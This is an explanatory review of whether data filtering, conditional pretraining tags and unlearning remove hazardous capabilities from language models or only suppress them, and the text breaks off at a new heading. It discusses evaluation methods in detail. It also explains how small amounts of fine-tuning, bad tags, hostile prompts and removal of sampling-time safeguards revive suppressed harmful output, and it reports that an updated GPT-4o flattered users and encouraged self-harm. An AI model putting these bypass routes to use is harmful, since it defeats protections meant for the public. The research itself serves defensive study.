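# Whether pretraining interventions remove harmful capabilities or only suppress their expression

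## Lacking a capability and not showing it

Some of the text a large language model learns from covers subjects that its developer would rather the model could not help with, such as making biological weapons. The developer can address this during pretraining by keeping the hazardous text out of the training data, or by leaving it in but labeling it so that the knowledge seldom surfaces in later answers. Either way, the finished model may look harmless, but ordinary use does not show whether it is unable to help or merely unlikely to.

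Two models can both answer the same hazardous question with a vague, useless paragraph for different reasons. One never saw a document on the subject, while the other trained on thousands of them before its developer steered it away from the subject. Nobody could tell from the replies which model is which. With a handful of further training examples, the second model may give a good answer, but the first would have to learn the subject before it could.

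### From raw text to assistant

Training starts with pretraining, in which the model predicts the next piece of text across an enormous collection and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) to reduce its errors. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reports that this stage uses billions or trillions of examples and takes weeks or months of computing on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised processors. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it receives and does not yet act as an assistant. Developers turn it into an assistant through post-training, in which they train it on examples of good answers and reward the kinds of answer they want, including refusals.

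Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Developers do this in post-training, but anyone with a copy of the weights can also do it for purposes the developer didn't intend.

A model learns most of what it knows during pretraining. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies for this and adds that knowledge is hard to remove once learned. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) opens by citing a finding that may explain why. Jain and colleagues (2023) found that fine-tuning typically adds a thin "wrapper" over a model's abilities but leaves them in place, so later fine-tuning on a related task quickly revives them. If that is right, the time to prevent a capability is before the base model exists.

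### Can't and won't

A capability is what a model can do under some prompt or after a little further training, whether or not it does so by default. A disposition is which of those things the model tends to do. Romero, Li and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, but call a disposition a "propensity".

The clause about further training needs a defence. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites a philosophical account on which a system has a capability just when it would reliably succeed if it "tried". It is not obvious what trying means for a language model, but fine-tuning on the task comes closest to guaranteeing it. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) uses a stricter definition, on which a capability is latent if prompting or steering can bring it out and absent if the model needs explicit training to acquire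 it. When judging safeguards, this definition could count a capability as absent even though a little fine-tuning would restore it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) cites work on machine unlearning, which is training applied after pretraining that tries to remove knowledge from a model. In that work, fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples broke leading methods. Ten unrelated examples cannot have taught the model the missing subject, so the knowledge must still have been in the model.

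Capabilities and dispositions also affect performance differently, and *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for each. For capabilities it uses the standard model from psychological testing, in which the chance of success on a test item is σ(a(θ − b)). Here θ is the subject's capability, b is the item's difficulty, a sets how steeply the chance rises with capability, and σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. More capability never lowers this chance. For dispositions the paper multiplies a rising curve by a falling one and rescales the product, so success is likely only when the disposition falls within a band. Its example is a choice between a certain $10, an even chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The correct choice is the even chance of $30, which is worth the most on average ($15, against $10 and $5). A reckless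 model picks the 1% chance of $500 and a timid one picks the $10, so both get the item wrong even if their arithmetic is perfect.

Removal means that the model lacks the capability, while suppression means that the model has it but seldom expresses it.

The literature on machine unlearning uses "removal" and "suppression" a little differently. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) uses "removal" to mean that particular training data no longer influence the weights, and "suppression" to mean that particular content stays out of the outputs. It warns against treating these goals as interchangeable. A developer could delete every copyrighted picture of Spiderman from the training data and still end up with a model that draws something very like Spiderman, because models generalise beyond the examples they saw. Deleting text therefore doesn't guarantee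 that a capability is removed, and somebody has to check whether it was. *SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning for language models, classifies methods by intent rather than result, as "removal-intended" or "suppression-intended".

### Why a bad answer leaves the question open

A model that scores no better than chance on a test of hazardous knowledge may lack the knowledge, or it may have the knowledge but have learned to answer such questions badly. A refusal doesn't settle which is true, because a developer can train a model to decline questions about a subject it has never encountered. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that, before any fine-tuning, a model with a latent capability and a model without that capability can get identical scores.

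A little further training may bring out a capability that a model has but doesn't show, whereas a model that lacks the capability has to learn the content itself from that training. Donoway and colleagues propose measuring how much the training supplies in bits. Each time the model meets a new training example, its loss (the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct answer) is the number of bits needed to convey that answer. They add up these losses over n examples, each measured before the model has learned from it, and subtract n times the finished model's average loss on fresh examples. The difference is the amount of usable structure that training has added to the weights. Early improvement can be misleading, because a model also improves quickly at first when it is only learning the expected answer format, which has little to do with the subject.

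The difference between lacking a capability and not showing it is one of degree. A language model can in principle write almost anything, because it gives practically every string of words some probability above zero. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, therefore ask what a model can produce within a finite budget of sampling, search and training. Some behaviours appear in ordinary use, some appear only after many samples, and some require a series of unlikely intermediate steps.

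Their mathematics shows what suppression looks like from the inside. Suppose a developer rewards some answers over others while holding the model close to its starting point. Let p(x) be the probability of answer x before training, q(x) its probability afterwards, R(x) its reward, and β the strength of the hold. At the optimum, for any two answers x and y,

log(q(x)/q(y)) = log(p(x)/p(y)) + (R(x) − R(y))/β.

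Suppose a hazardous answer and a refusal start out equally likely. A reward gap of 7β in favour of refusing makes the hazardous answer about 1,100 times rarer than the refusal. This training doesn't delete the answer, so if somebody else later applies a gap of the same size in the other direction, the two become equally likely again. If the model effectively never produces an answer, rewards can't bring it back, because training can reward only answers the model produces, and somebody has to supply the content from outside.

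A model can also fall between these cases by partly learning a capability. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) gives the example of GPT-2, a 2019 language model. Its developers trained it on English documents that occasionally contained a French phrase, yet it could produce basic French when prompted. A filter that misses stray sentences may likewise leave a model with a partly learned capability.

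Enough further training defeats any safeguard. Casper and colleagues say this is true of every model, and conclude that developers can only hope to make harmful fine-tuning burdensome. EleutherAI, the research organisation that trained the filtered models in the *Deep Ignorance* study, likewise claims in its post of the same name that the models resist further training, not that they are immune to it. A claim of removal therefore needs to state how many training examples or steps the model was given and still failed. It also needs to distinguish recovery from relearning, because only recovery counts against removal. In recovery, further training brings back something the model already held, while in relearning the model acquires the subject from the new training data.

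### Filtering and tagging

Data filtering excludes selected documents, or selected tokens (the word fragments that models process), from what a model learns from in pretraining. The aim is to keep the model from ever acquiring the knowledge they contain. O'Brien and colleagues, who filtered biology text related to weapons, hypothesised that attackers would find it much harder to draw harmful behaviour from a model that had no chance to learn the underlying facts. Unlearning research judges removal against a model retrained from scratch without the offending data, and filtering amounts to doing that retraining in advance. It has the same weakness that Bogen and colleagues describe. Casper and colleagues list as an open question whether unsafe capabilities can emerge from harmless text that a filter lets through. Filtering also affects only what the weights hold, so a filtered model can still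 use hazardous information that somebody includes in its input, as Tse and colleagues note.

Conditional pretraining keeps unacceptable text in the training data. The developer tags text by how acceptable it is, the model learns what sort of writing follows each tag, and at the time of use the tag for acceptable text steers the output. Rathi and Radford place work of this kind, such as adding control tokens for toxicity, among the interventions that encourage aligned behaviour. These interventions target the model's disposition. Because the model still trains on the unacceptable text, the design gives no reason to expect that it will lack the knowledge in that text. One argument for accepting this is that a model may need some acquaintance with harmful material to recognise it and respond properly.

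### Who can retrain the model

How much the difference matters depends on who controls the weights. The company behind a closed-weight model keeps the weights on its own servers and gives users access through an interface, so it can screen questions and answers, close accounts and withdraw a bad release. Casper and colleagues give the example of OpenAI, which updated GPT-4o in April 2025 and returned to the old version after outside testers reported that the new one flattered users and encouraged self-harm. Suppression inside such a model is one safeguard among several, none of them fully reliable. Rathi and Radford observe that easy jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) defeat even the screening systems. Some companies also sell fine-tuning as a service, which Tse and colleagues count as another way past a hosted model's guardrails.

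Anyone can download an open-weight model and switch off any screening software that comes with it, and the developer cannot recall the copies. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b had more than 3 million downloads a month when Casper and colleagues wrote. The only safeguards left are those trained into the weights, and the ones added after pretraining have been weak. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples can reverse techniques meant to make open models resist misuse. Not every misuser needs the skill to do this, because one competent team can remove the safeguards and post the resulting model for everyone else.

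Tse and colleagues, writing for the Chinese organisations Concordia AI and Z.AI (the latter a developer of open-weight models), argue that evaluators should judge an open release by what a well-resourced actor could extract from it through fine-tuning, not by how it behaves when released. They rate filtering among the strongest defences available because nobody can reactivate a capability the model never learned. That reason is nearly true by definition, but whether a given filter actually prevents the model from learning the capability is an empirical question. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also ranks data curation as state of the art for resisting harmful fine-tuning, but acknowledges that researchers do not yet know which types of capability it works for.

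The same division runs through the arguments developers make when they want to show that a model is safe to deploy. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, sort these into four kinds:

- inability: the system could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting;
- control: measures around the system would stop it;
- trustworthiness: the system could do the harm but reliably behaves as intended;
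- deference: credible AI advisers vouch for it.

A safety argument from inability requires that the harmful capability be removed. In Clymer and colleagues' version, a team of testers identifies ways people might misuse an unrestricted system, for instance after an open release, and devises stand-in tasks that any such misuse would require. The system must fail these tasks even after fine-tuning aimed at making it succeed. The developer must also show that this fine-tuning is good at drawing out what the system can do, and that the failure will persist through any changes made while the system is in use. If the capability were only suppressed, the fine-tuning would bring it back. An argument from trustworthiness can still hold in that case, because it assumes the system has the capability and relies on its good behaviour.

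*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) expects early safety cases to rely on inability, and developers to need other arguments once their systems cross dangerous thresholds. Removal through filtering could in principle let developers keep using the inability argument for one subject in a model that is strong at everything else. O'Brien and colleagues see their work as a step towards such arguments for closed-weight models, but are more cautious about open-weight ones, where they call their safeguards useful but breakable. They are right to be more cautious there. A company that keeps the weights can fine-tune its model harder than any outsider will be able to. Once the weights are public, outsiders can keep trying indefinitely and can always train for longer than the company's testers did.

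## Fine-tuning and probing on models whose hidden abilities are known

A recovery test can go wrong if the fine-tuning teaches the model the capability the tester is looking for, or if it fails to bring out a capability the model already has. Researchers can catch both errors by trying the test on a model whose training they controlled, because they already know what that model learned.

### A wrapper around an old ability

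Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, built models with known abilities to find out whether fine-tuning deletes an ability or only changes how the model uses it. They made some with Tracr, a tool that compiles a short program into the weights of a transformer (the kind of neural network behind modern language models), so that the model did exactly what the program described. Others were small transformers trained in the ordinary way on strings of letters. Symbols in each string marked which task the model should perform, such as counting the a's.

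In the main experiment, pretraining taught a model to count letters, mostly a's. Fine-tuning then trained it to count only b's. In some runs, the researchers gave every fine-tuning string exactly one more b than a, so the model could get every answer right by counting the a's and adding one. When b's had been the target in only 0.1% of the counting examples during pretraining, the fine-tuned model did well only on strings that fitted this pattern, so it was apparently still counting a's.

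Jain and colleagues call the added step a "wrapper". When the fine-tuning had used small weight updates, they could make the model count a's again by deleting only 5 to 15 neurons, though it got worse at counting b's. They could also usually read the correct number of a's from the model's intermediate layers, using the linear probes described below. This was harder only when the updates were larger and b's had been rare in pretraining.

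They then trained the models to count a's again. Models that had often practised b's in pretraining regained the old ability within 100 to 1,000 steps, and models that had rarely done so took about 3,000. A comparison model that had learned to count b's but never a's needed 4,500 steps and larger updates to reach perfect accuracy. The difference between 3,000 and 4,500 steps would be weak evidence by itself that the old ability had survived, but the results from deleting neurons and from the probes are stronger evidence.

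The team repeated the experiment with small language models that write English stories on request. They fine-tuned these models to stop writing plot twists, then trained them to write twists again. As a control, they pretrained another model on stories without twists, a small-scale version of data filtering. One of their three suppression procedures, run with two sizes of weight update, reduced the rate of twists to exactly that of the control. The table shows the share of stories with a twist as retraining progressed.

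| Steps of retraining | Suppressed model, first run | Suppressed model, second run | Model that never saw twists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 12% | 12% |
| 30 | 56% | 44% | 31% |
| 300 | 69% | 81% | 44% |
| 3,000 | 75% | 81% | 81% |

Suppression and removal differ in how quickly the models changed, which a tester would miss by looking only at the top and bottom rows. Nearly all the published percentages are multiples of one sixteenth, so each is probably based on about sixteen stories, and the gap between 56% and 31% is four stories. The loss curves are firmer evidence. Within 30 to 300 steps, the suppressed models' loss on twist stories fell to a level that the control never reached.

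These are toy models, and a wrapper around a counting rule may not reflect what happens in a large model. *Representational Inertia* (2026) supports the idea in more ordinary language models, finding that fine-tuned models can stay compatible with the internal representations of the models they came from.

### Training on some facts and testing on others

The speed at which fine-tuning restores a capability is an awkward measure of what the model already knew. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, point out that testers have no reliable baseline for how fast a capability must return to count as recovered. Some safeguards also work by slowing fine-tuning, so a slow return does not necessarily mean the knowledge was gone.

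Their alternative uses facts that don't help a model guess one another, such as the year a king took the throne and the year an arcade game came out. The tester randomly splits a set of facts that the developer has tried to remove, fine-tunes the model on one part, and tests it only on the other. If the model improves on the facts it wasn't trained on, it must have held them already. Suppression usually affects all the facts in much the same way, so training that undoes it for some of them tends to undo it for the rest.

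Deeb and Roger also say precisely what removal would mean. The World Health Organization dates from 1948. Imagine that the true date had been 1949 and that a model had learned that instead. If unlearning really removes the fact, the weights it leaves behind should not be predictably different in the two cases. Let Y be the answer, θ the weights after training and U(θ) the weights after unlearning. Removal then requires

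I(U(θ); Y) = 0,

where I is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. Accuracy on the untrained facts is a practical stand-in for this quantity. High accuracy means that the weights still carry the answers, while accuracy near chance means that they probably carry little.

They ran the test mainly on Llama 3 8B, an open-weight model from Meta. The facts came from four sources: dates of twentieth-century events, general exam questions, a benchmark called WMDP, and birth years of people with randomly generated names. WMDP tests proxy knowledge, meaning harmless knowledge close to a hazardous subject, and many of its questions overlap. Deeb and Roger cut 3,260 of them to 785 to make sure that no question gave away another. In every case the model trained on 628 questions and answered 157 others. They measured

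recovery rate = (accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining) / (accuracy of the original model after the same retraining).

For knowledge from pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% for all three unlearning methods tested, as long as unlearning had lowered the model's accuracy on other subjects by no more than 5%. One method, RMU, disrupts a model's activations on hazardous text. Even when RMU was applied to the dates of events so strongly that the model's accuracy on other material fell to 25%, retraining brought back most of the forgotten dates.

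The ratio slightly overstates recovery because a model can get about a quarter of the four-option questions right by guessing. If the original model scored 60%, guessing alone would give a recovery rate of 42%. Even so, 88% is far more than guessing could produce.

Two further experiments check the test itself. In the first, the researchers took a model that had never seen the random birth years and retrained it on some of them. Its best accuracy on the rest was 31.2%, not far above chance, so the retraining taught it almost nothing about them. In the second, they built a model that was certain to still hold the facts after unlearning. They taught it birth years by adjusting only the first half of its layers, until it scored 98%, and then ran unlearning on only the second half. Accuracy fell to 35%, even though the layers that held the facts had not changed. Retraining on some of the birth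 years brought accuracy on the others back to 83%.

In the ordinary version of the birth-year experiment, where unlearning could change any layer, recovery rates for two of the three methods stayed below 35%, about what a model with no knowledge of the dates would get. Deeb and Roger suspect the difference arose because the model had learned the birth years by fine-tuning, which may make shallow changes that are easy to undo. If so, studies that insert invented facts into a model and then unlearn them will make unlearning look better than it is. However, retraining did recover the information with an earlier version of the list, which accidentally included a few names more than once with different birth years.

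### When the test does the teaching

The choice of questions matters a lot. In an invented example, a model takes a four-option test on the opening years of 200 lighthouses and scores 25%, the same as guessing.

One tester trains the model on the dates of 100 of the lighthouses and tests it on the other 100. It scores 70%. A second model, which has never read about lighthouses, gets the same training and scores 26%. If the first model knows a share k of the other 100 dates and guesses the rest with a one-in-four chance of being right, then k + (1 − k)/4 = 0.70, so k = 0.60. The training therefore recovered about 60 dates that were already in the weights.

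Another tester trains the model on all 200 lighthouses and tests it on 100 of them. It again scores 70%, but so does the model that had never read about lighthouses. The training supplied the answers, so this is relearning, and the score doesn't show whether the first model knew any of the dates beforehand. If the model that had never read about lighthouses had scored only 40%, the 30-point gap would have been evidence that the first model already knew some of the dates, despite the weaker test design.

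Fine-tuning a model on some facts and testing it on the rest works only if the facts are independent. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, found that this isn't true of TOFU, a popular benchmark of questions and answers about 200 invented authors. They fine-tuned Phi-1.5, a small model released before TOFU existed, on 100, 200 or 500 multiple-choice questions about these authors. Its accuracy on the held-back questions rose significantly, although it could not have known the answers beforehand. The invented biographies evidently share patterns that help a model guess. A tester who saw the same rise in an unlearned model might have mistaken it for recovered knowledge.

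Even a prompt can teach a model some of the answers it is being tested on. Feng and colleagues re-examined an earlier experiment in which other researchers had optimised a string of text, placed before each question, to draw unlearned answers out of a model. They estimate that the string could hold about 1,500 bits and that the correct answers it brought out amounted to about 1,430, so in principle the string could have contained the answers. They recommend that testers limit and report how much information a test puts into the model, which fits with the measurement in bits that Donoway and colleagues proposed.

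Fine-tuning can also improve scores by giving the model practice with a form of question. In *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (2026), models trained on one form of question became better at answering questions of that form about facts they had seen only as plain statements. They improved even when the practice questions were about other facts and had wrong answers. This helps explain why retraining on some facts brings out others, but such practice may also help an ordinary model. Deeb and Roger allow for this by giving the original model the same retraining before comparing the two models.

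General damage also complicates these tests, because unlearning sometimes harms a model so badly that it answers everything poorly, and further training may then repair its general ability. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) reports a case in which fine-tuning partly repaired a collapsed model without restoring the targeted knowledge. Testers can check for general repair by measuring other subjects as well. In *A mean teacher algorithm for unlearning of language models* (2025), a model unlearned a set of news articles, and ordinary instruction tuning on unrelated data then raised its score on those articles from 40.2 to 58.1. Its score on a general exam also rose, from 33.2 to 40.8, so there was some general repair. But its score on news that the unlearning was supposed to spare rose only from 51.6 to 53.8. General repair would presumably have helped with both sets of news, so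 most of the gain on the forgotten articles looks like recovery of the unlearned knowledge.

Benign fine-tuning has given similar results elsewhere. Feng and colleagues cite an experiment in which training on five examples from outside the forgotten material raised an unlearned model's score on the biology part of WMDP from 29.9% to 62.4%, close to the 64.4% it had scored before unlearning. *BLUR* (2025) found that scores on forgotten material rose even when the training text was barely related to it, and rose more when the text was closely related. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) found that similar sentence structure mattered more than a shared topic. This again suggests the training restores access to old knowledge and adds little new content.

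A large gain is harder to interpret when the fine-tuning data comes from the target subject. In *Where, What, and How to Forget* (2026), an unlearned model's score on the WMDP biology questions rose from 38.9% to 61.0% after brief training on 100 examples from the subject. Its score before unlearning was 64.8%. Most of the gain is probably recovery, since 100 examples is so few. But WMDP questions overlap, so some of the gain may be new learning. Measuring how much was recovered would require giving the same training to a model that had never learned the subject.

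The table sets out what a tester can conclude from each design.

| Design | What a large gain shows | What little or no gain shows |
|---|---|---|
| Benign fine-tuning | The model very probably held the capability, provided that its general ability did not rise by as much | This training did not lift the suppression, if there was any |
| Fine-tuning on part of the target subject, with a test on the rest | The model held the untrained facts, provided that they are independent of the trained ones | Some evidence of removal, unless the model hides each fact separately |
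| Adversarial fine-tuning on all of the target subject | Recovery or relearning; the final score cannot distinguish them | High tamper resistance against that amount of training |
| The same fine-tuning on a model that never saw the data | The training teaches the subject, so an equal gain in the tested model is no sign of recovery | The training teaches little, so a large gain in the tested model is recovery |

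Fine-tuning a model on part of a subject and testing it on the rest works for facts but not for skills. Deeb and Roger give the example of coding, where practice on some problems helps with almost all the others. Writing plot twists is similar, because any set of examples teaches the whole skill. For abilities like these, testers have to compare the model with one that never saw the data, as Jain and colleagues did.

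### Reading a model's activations

A linear probe looks for knowledge without changing the model's weights. The tester runs the model on many inputs, records the activations h at one layer (the numbers that the network computes on the way to its answer) and trains a simple classifier to predict some label from them:

ŷ = g(Wh + b).

Here ŷ is the predicted label, W and b are the probe's own weights, and g converts the result into probabilities. If the probe predicts well on new inputs, the activations contain easily readable information about the label. This helps distinguish suppression from removal, because a model may carry information through its middle layers and then discard it before answering. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) reports this pattern for various unlearning methods on three benchmarks.

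A probe is itself a trained model, so it can learn the task from its own training examples. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much this problem matters. They trained probes to read parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. They then gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and trained the same kinds of probe to predict those labels instead. Because the labels were random, a probe could succeed only by memorising them.

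A linear probe scored 97.2% on parts of speech and 71.2% on the random labels. A larger probe, with an extra layer, scored 97.3% and 92.8%. The two did almost equally well on the real task, but the larger probe could have got most of its score by memorising. Hewitt and Liang call the gap between a probe's two scores its "selectivity", which was 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the larger one. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises how they built the random task, but agrees that probes need a baseline.

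For unlearning, the natural baseline is a model that never saw the data. *An Illusion of Unlearning?* (Gao, Unal and colleagues, 2026) provides one for image classifiers. The researchers made models forget one of ten categories of picture, so that the models never chose it, and then trained a probe to recognise that category from the last layer before the output. The probe recognised 94% of the category's pictures in the original model. It still recognised 77% in a model retrained from scratch without that category, because it could use what the model had learned from the other nine.

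Gao and colleagues conclude that current methods often leave the information in place, but their baseline, a model retrained without the pictures, supports this for only some methods. After one method, the probe scored 92%, well above its score on the retrained model. After two others, it scored 75% and 67%, no better than on the retrained model. Without that baseline, all three methods would have appeared to leave the information in place. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) likewise argues that testers should compare an unlearned model's internal representations with those of a retrained one.

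Probes can also detect information that a model doesn't use. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) tested this on BERT, an early language model from Google. A probe reading BERT's activations was 85% accurate at identifying whether a word began a phrase, compared with 59% for always giving the more common answer. After the researchers erased that information from the activations, BERT predicted words with 94.2% accuracy, compared with 94.0% before. Erasing information about broad parts of speech reduced accuracy from 94.1% to 61.9%, while erasing the same number of random directions reduced it only to 89.7%. The probe's accuracy on a property did not predict how much BERT depended on that property.

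A successful probe on a model that doesn't show an ability has at least two explanations. The model may have the complete ability, which training has cut off from the output, or it may contain only traces that could never produce a useful answer. Fine-tuning can help to decide between them. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, their survey of interpretability research, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) accept probes for finding information and suggesting hypotheses, but not for judging whether a model is safe.

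Probes that find nothing are even less informative, because the information may be in a form too complex for a linear classifier, or it may be in the weights without appearing in the activations that the tester recorded. Deeb and Roger note that probes do poorly on models after RMU, even though jailbreaks can still get those models to answer.

### What a failed attempt leaves open

If fine-tuning restores a capability and a control rules out relearning, the result gives a minimum for what the model held. If fine-tuning fails, the model could still hold any amount of hidden knowledge. Deeb and Roger note that their own test has this limitation. If a method hid each fact in a different part of the network, training on some facts might not recover the others, even though all of them would still be there.

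Whether an unlearned model appears to recover its knowledge can depend on how testers score the answers and how hard the questions are. Feng and colleagues fine-tuned unlearned models and scored them on multiple-choice questions in two ways. The models came close to their original accuracy when the answer was taken to be the letter they gave the highest probability, but some did not when the probabilities of the written-out answers were compared instead. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) found that, for most of its models, questions that require several steps of reasoning brought back more of the forgotten knowledge than simple ones did.

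A convincing case for removal therefore requires that several different attempts to recover the ability fail, and that the tested model do no better than one never trained on the data. Data filtering complicates that comparison, because the filtered model is itself supposed to be the one never trained on the data. Researchers usually measure instead how much more training the filtered model needs to learn the subject than a suppressed model needs to recover it. In *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), for example, a strictly filtered model needed 92 million tokens of the target subject to match an unfiltered model, while an unlearned model needed 13 million. This is good evidence that the filtered model held less knowledge of the subject, but not that it held none, since even a strict filter can miss relevant text. To be sure that a model had never been trained on the subject, researchers would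 need as much control over its training data as Jain and colleagues had in their small experiments.

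## Pretraining with tags for good and bad text

A developer who pretrains a model with tags deliberately includes the bad text, so the model has certainly seen it. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) tested this approach in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* on offensive remarks, personal information and untidy computer code. Compared with filtering and three other methods, tags gave the best overall balance between avoiding bad output and staying capable.

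The researchers kept the bad text because high-quality text was already in short supply, and studies they cited had found that filtering could make models less capable and less robust. They also doubted that later training could easily remove bad behavior, since large models are slow to forget their training data.

### From a score to a tag

The method, which Korbak and colleagues call conditional training, has four steps:

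1. An automatic scorer R rates each segment of a document (a sentence of prose or a line of code), with higher scores for better text.
2. The developer puts a good tag before the segment if its score is at or above a threshold t, and a bad tag if it is below.
3. The model trains on the tagged text in the ordinary way, learning to predict both the tags and the words.
4. When someone uses the model, its text begins after a good tag.

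For a document with segments x¹ to xⁿ and tags c¹ to cⁿ, training maximises

log π(c¹, x¹, …, cⁿ, xⁿ),

where π is the probability that the model gives to the whole sequence. Earlier researchers had put tags on whole documents, but Korbak and colleagues found that tagging each segment worked much better. They also left a random 1% of sentences untagged, which slightly improved the models' general ability.

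The scorer depended on the kind of bad text. For toxicity, defined as rude or disrespectful remarks that might drive someone out of a discussion, the scorer was a classifier called Detoxify, and R was minus the probability that the sentence was toxic. For personal information, R was minus the number per character of items such as email addresses and phone numbers. For code, R was minus the number per character of violations of PEP 8, the Python style guide. In the last two cases, a segment got the good tag only if the scorer found no such items or violations.

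The model learns to predict tags as well as words, so it could produce a bad tag in the middle of a passage and continue with bad text. Korbak and colleagues prevented this by setting the probability of the bad tag to zero in the software that samples text from the model. That part of the safeguard is outside the weights, so anyone who downloads them can leave it out.

### Why the bad text stays in the weights

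The loss on a single segment x with tag c splits into two parts:

−log π(c, x) = −log π(c) − log π(x | c).

The first is the cost of predicting the tag, and the second is the cost of predicting the words once the tag is known. If a share q of the segments carry the bad tag, the average cost of predicting the words is

q · E[−log π(x | bad)] + (1 − q) · E[−log π(x | good)],

where each E is an average over the segments with that tag. Training can lower the term for bad text only by making the model better at predicting bad text after the bad tag.

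With enough data and a large enough network, the model would match p, the true distribution of text, under each tag. Weighting the two by how often the tags occur then gives

q · p(x | bad) + (1 − q) · p(x | good) = p(x),

which is what a model would learn from the same text without tags. So in the ideal case, the tagged model has learned everything an ordinary model would have learned, and also which text goes with which tag. Starting with the good tag leaves some of that knowledge unused, but it doesn't delete any. This is suppression by design.

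As an invented example, suppose that 5% of segments carry the bad tag, and that the average toxicity score is 0.6 after the bad tag and 0.001 after the good one. A model trained on the same text without tags produces the mixture:

0.05 × 0.6 + 0.95 × 0.001 ≈ 0.031.

The tagged model scores 0.001 after the good tag, about 31 times lower than an ordinary model. After the bad tag it still scores 0.6, because nothing in its training lowered that score. Anyone who can choose the tag can therefore get toxic text from this model more easily than from an ordinary one. A model trained on data with the bad 5% perfectly filtered out would also score 0.001, but no tag would switch it to producing toxic text.

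### Other ways to use the scores

Korbak and colleagues tried four other training objectives based on the same scores. Filtering works on whole documents. If avg R(x) is the average score of the segments in document x, the objective is

log π(x) if avg R(x) > t, and 0 otherwise,

so the model learns only from documents that score above the threshold. In practice the researchers discarded the rest and went through the remaining documents several times, to keep the total amount of training equal.

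Unlikelihood training keeps the bad segments in the data but trains the model to assign them lower probability. It maximises log(1 − π(token)) for each token in the bad segments and trains on good segments as usual. The model must still process the bad text, and it may have to recognise such text to avoid producing it.

Reward-weighted regression trains on everything but multiplies each segment's contribution by exp(R/β), where R is the segment's score and β controls how much the score matters. In the toxicity experiment, β was 1 and R ran from −1 to 0, so the most toxic sentence still had e⁻¹, or about 37%, of the weight of a harmless one. This helps explain why the method reduced toxicity only slightly. Advantage-weighted regression, which did about as poorly, replaces R with the difference between R and the model's own running estimate of it.

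Filtering is the only one of the five objectives that keeps low-scoring text out of training, but a document with a few bad sentences can still pass the filter if the rest of it raises the average score.

### How well the tags worked

For each method and each kind of bad text, the team pretrained a model the size of the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters (weights), on 3.32 billion tokens. They then generated 4,096 short samples from each model without a prompt and rated them with the same scorer that had guided the training.

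Ordinary pretraining gave an average toxicity score of 0.0141. Pretraining with tags gave 0.0011, about 13 times lower, and the score was still falling when training ended. Using the same scorer for training and evaluation probably makes all five methods look more effective than they are, because a model can learn to avoid what the scorer detects without avoiding everything a reader would find offensive.

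Filtering was the best or second-best method at avoiding bad text, and it beat tags on code style. But it also caused the largest loss of general capability for personal information and code. The researchers measured this loss by how far each model's predictions diverged from those of a much stronger model (GPT-3 for prose and a version of Codex for code). They averaged log(p(x)/π(x)) over texts drawn from the stronger model, where p is the stronger model's probability and π is the tested model's. They acknowledge that this measure favours models trained in the ordinary way, as GPT-3 was. In a test of writing working programs, when each model had 100 attempts per problem, filtering was the only method to match ordinary pretraining, and tags lost their lead.

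The filter was also severe. It kept only the best-scoring 25% of the data, which the model then read about four times, as the researchers explain in the comments on a LessWrong post about the paper, also titled *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*. A milder filter needn't hurt performance as much. *Adding Instructions during Pretraining* (Prabhumoye, Patwary and colleagues, 2023), a study from NVIDIA, replaced the most toxic 4% of samples with clean ones. The filtered models did as well as ordinary ones on five standard tests, but their chance of toxic output fell by only 17%. Together, the two studies suggest that the results of filtering depend heavily on where the developer sets the threshold, so neither settles whether filtering or tagging is better in general.

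#### Hostile prompts

A model that scores low on unprompted samples might still produce bad text when a user tries to get it. Korbak and colleagues therefore had another language model write prompts designed to draw out bad responses. It did this for ten rounds, each time building on the prompts that had worked best so far. On toxicity and personal information, the tagged models' average score after ten rounds was still up to ten times lower than that of ordinary models.

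The scores kept rising, though, and had not clearly levelled off by the tenth round. This happened with all five methods, including filtering, so the rise alone does not show that the tagged models had a hidden capability that the filtered ones lacked. A prompt full of insults makes further insults more likely in almost any language model.

Averages also don't show how the models did on the worst prompts. On toxicity, the most effective prompt found against the ordinary model produced an average score of 0.96, compared with 0.16 for the tagged model. On personal information, the tagged model did worse, at 0.058 compared with 0.036, though the search may have missed an equally effective prompt for the ordinary model. Still, the figures show that the good tag only makes bad text less likely, and that the words after it can outweigh it. Unlikelihood training was even more uneven. It was by far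 the most robust method on toxicity, where the most effective prompt scored only 0.008, but the least robust on personal information.

#### General language ability

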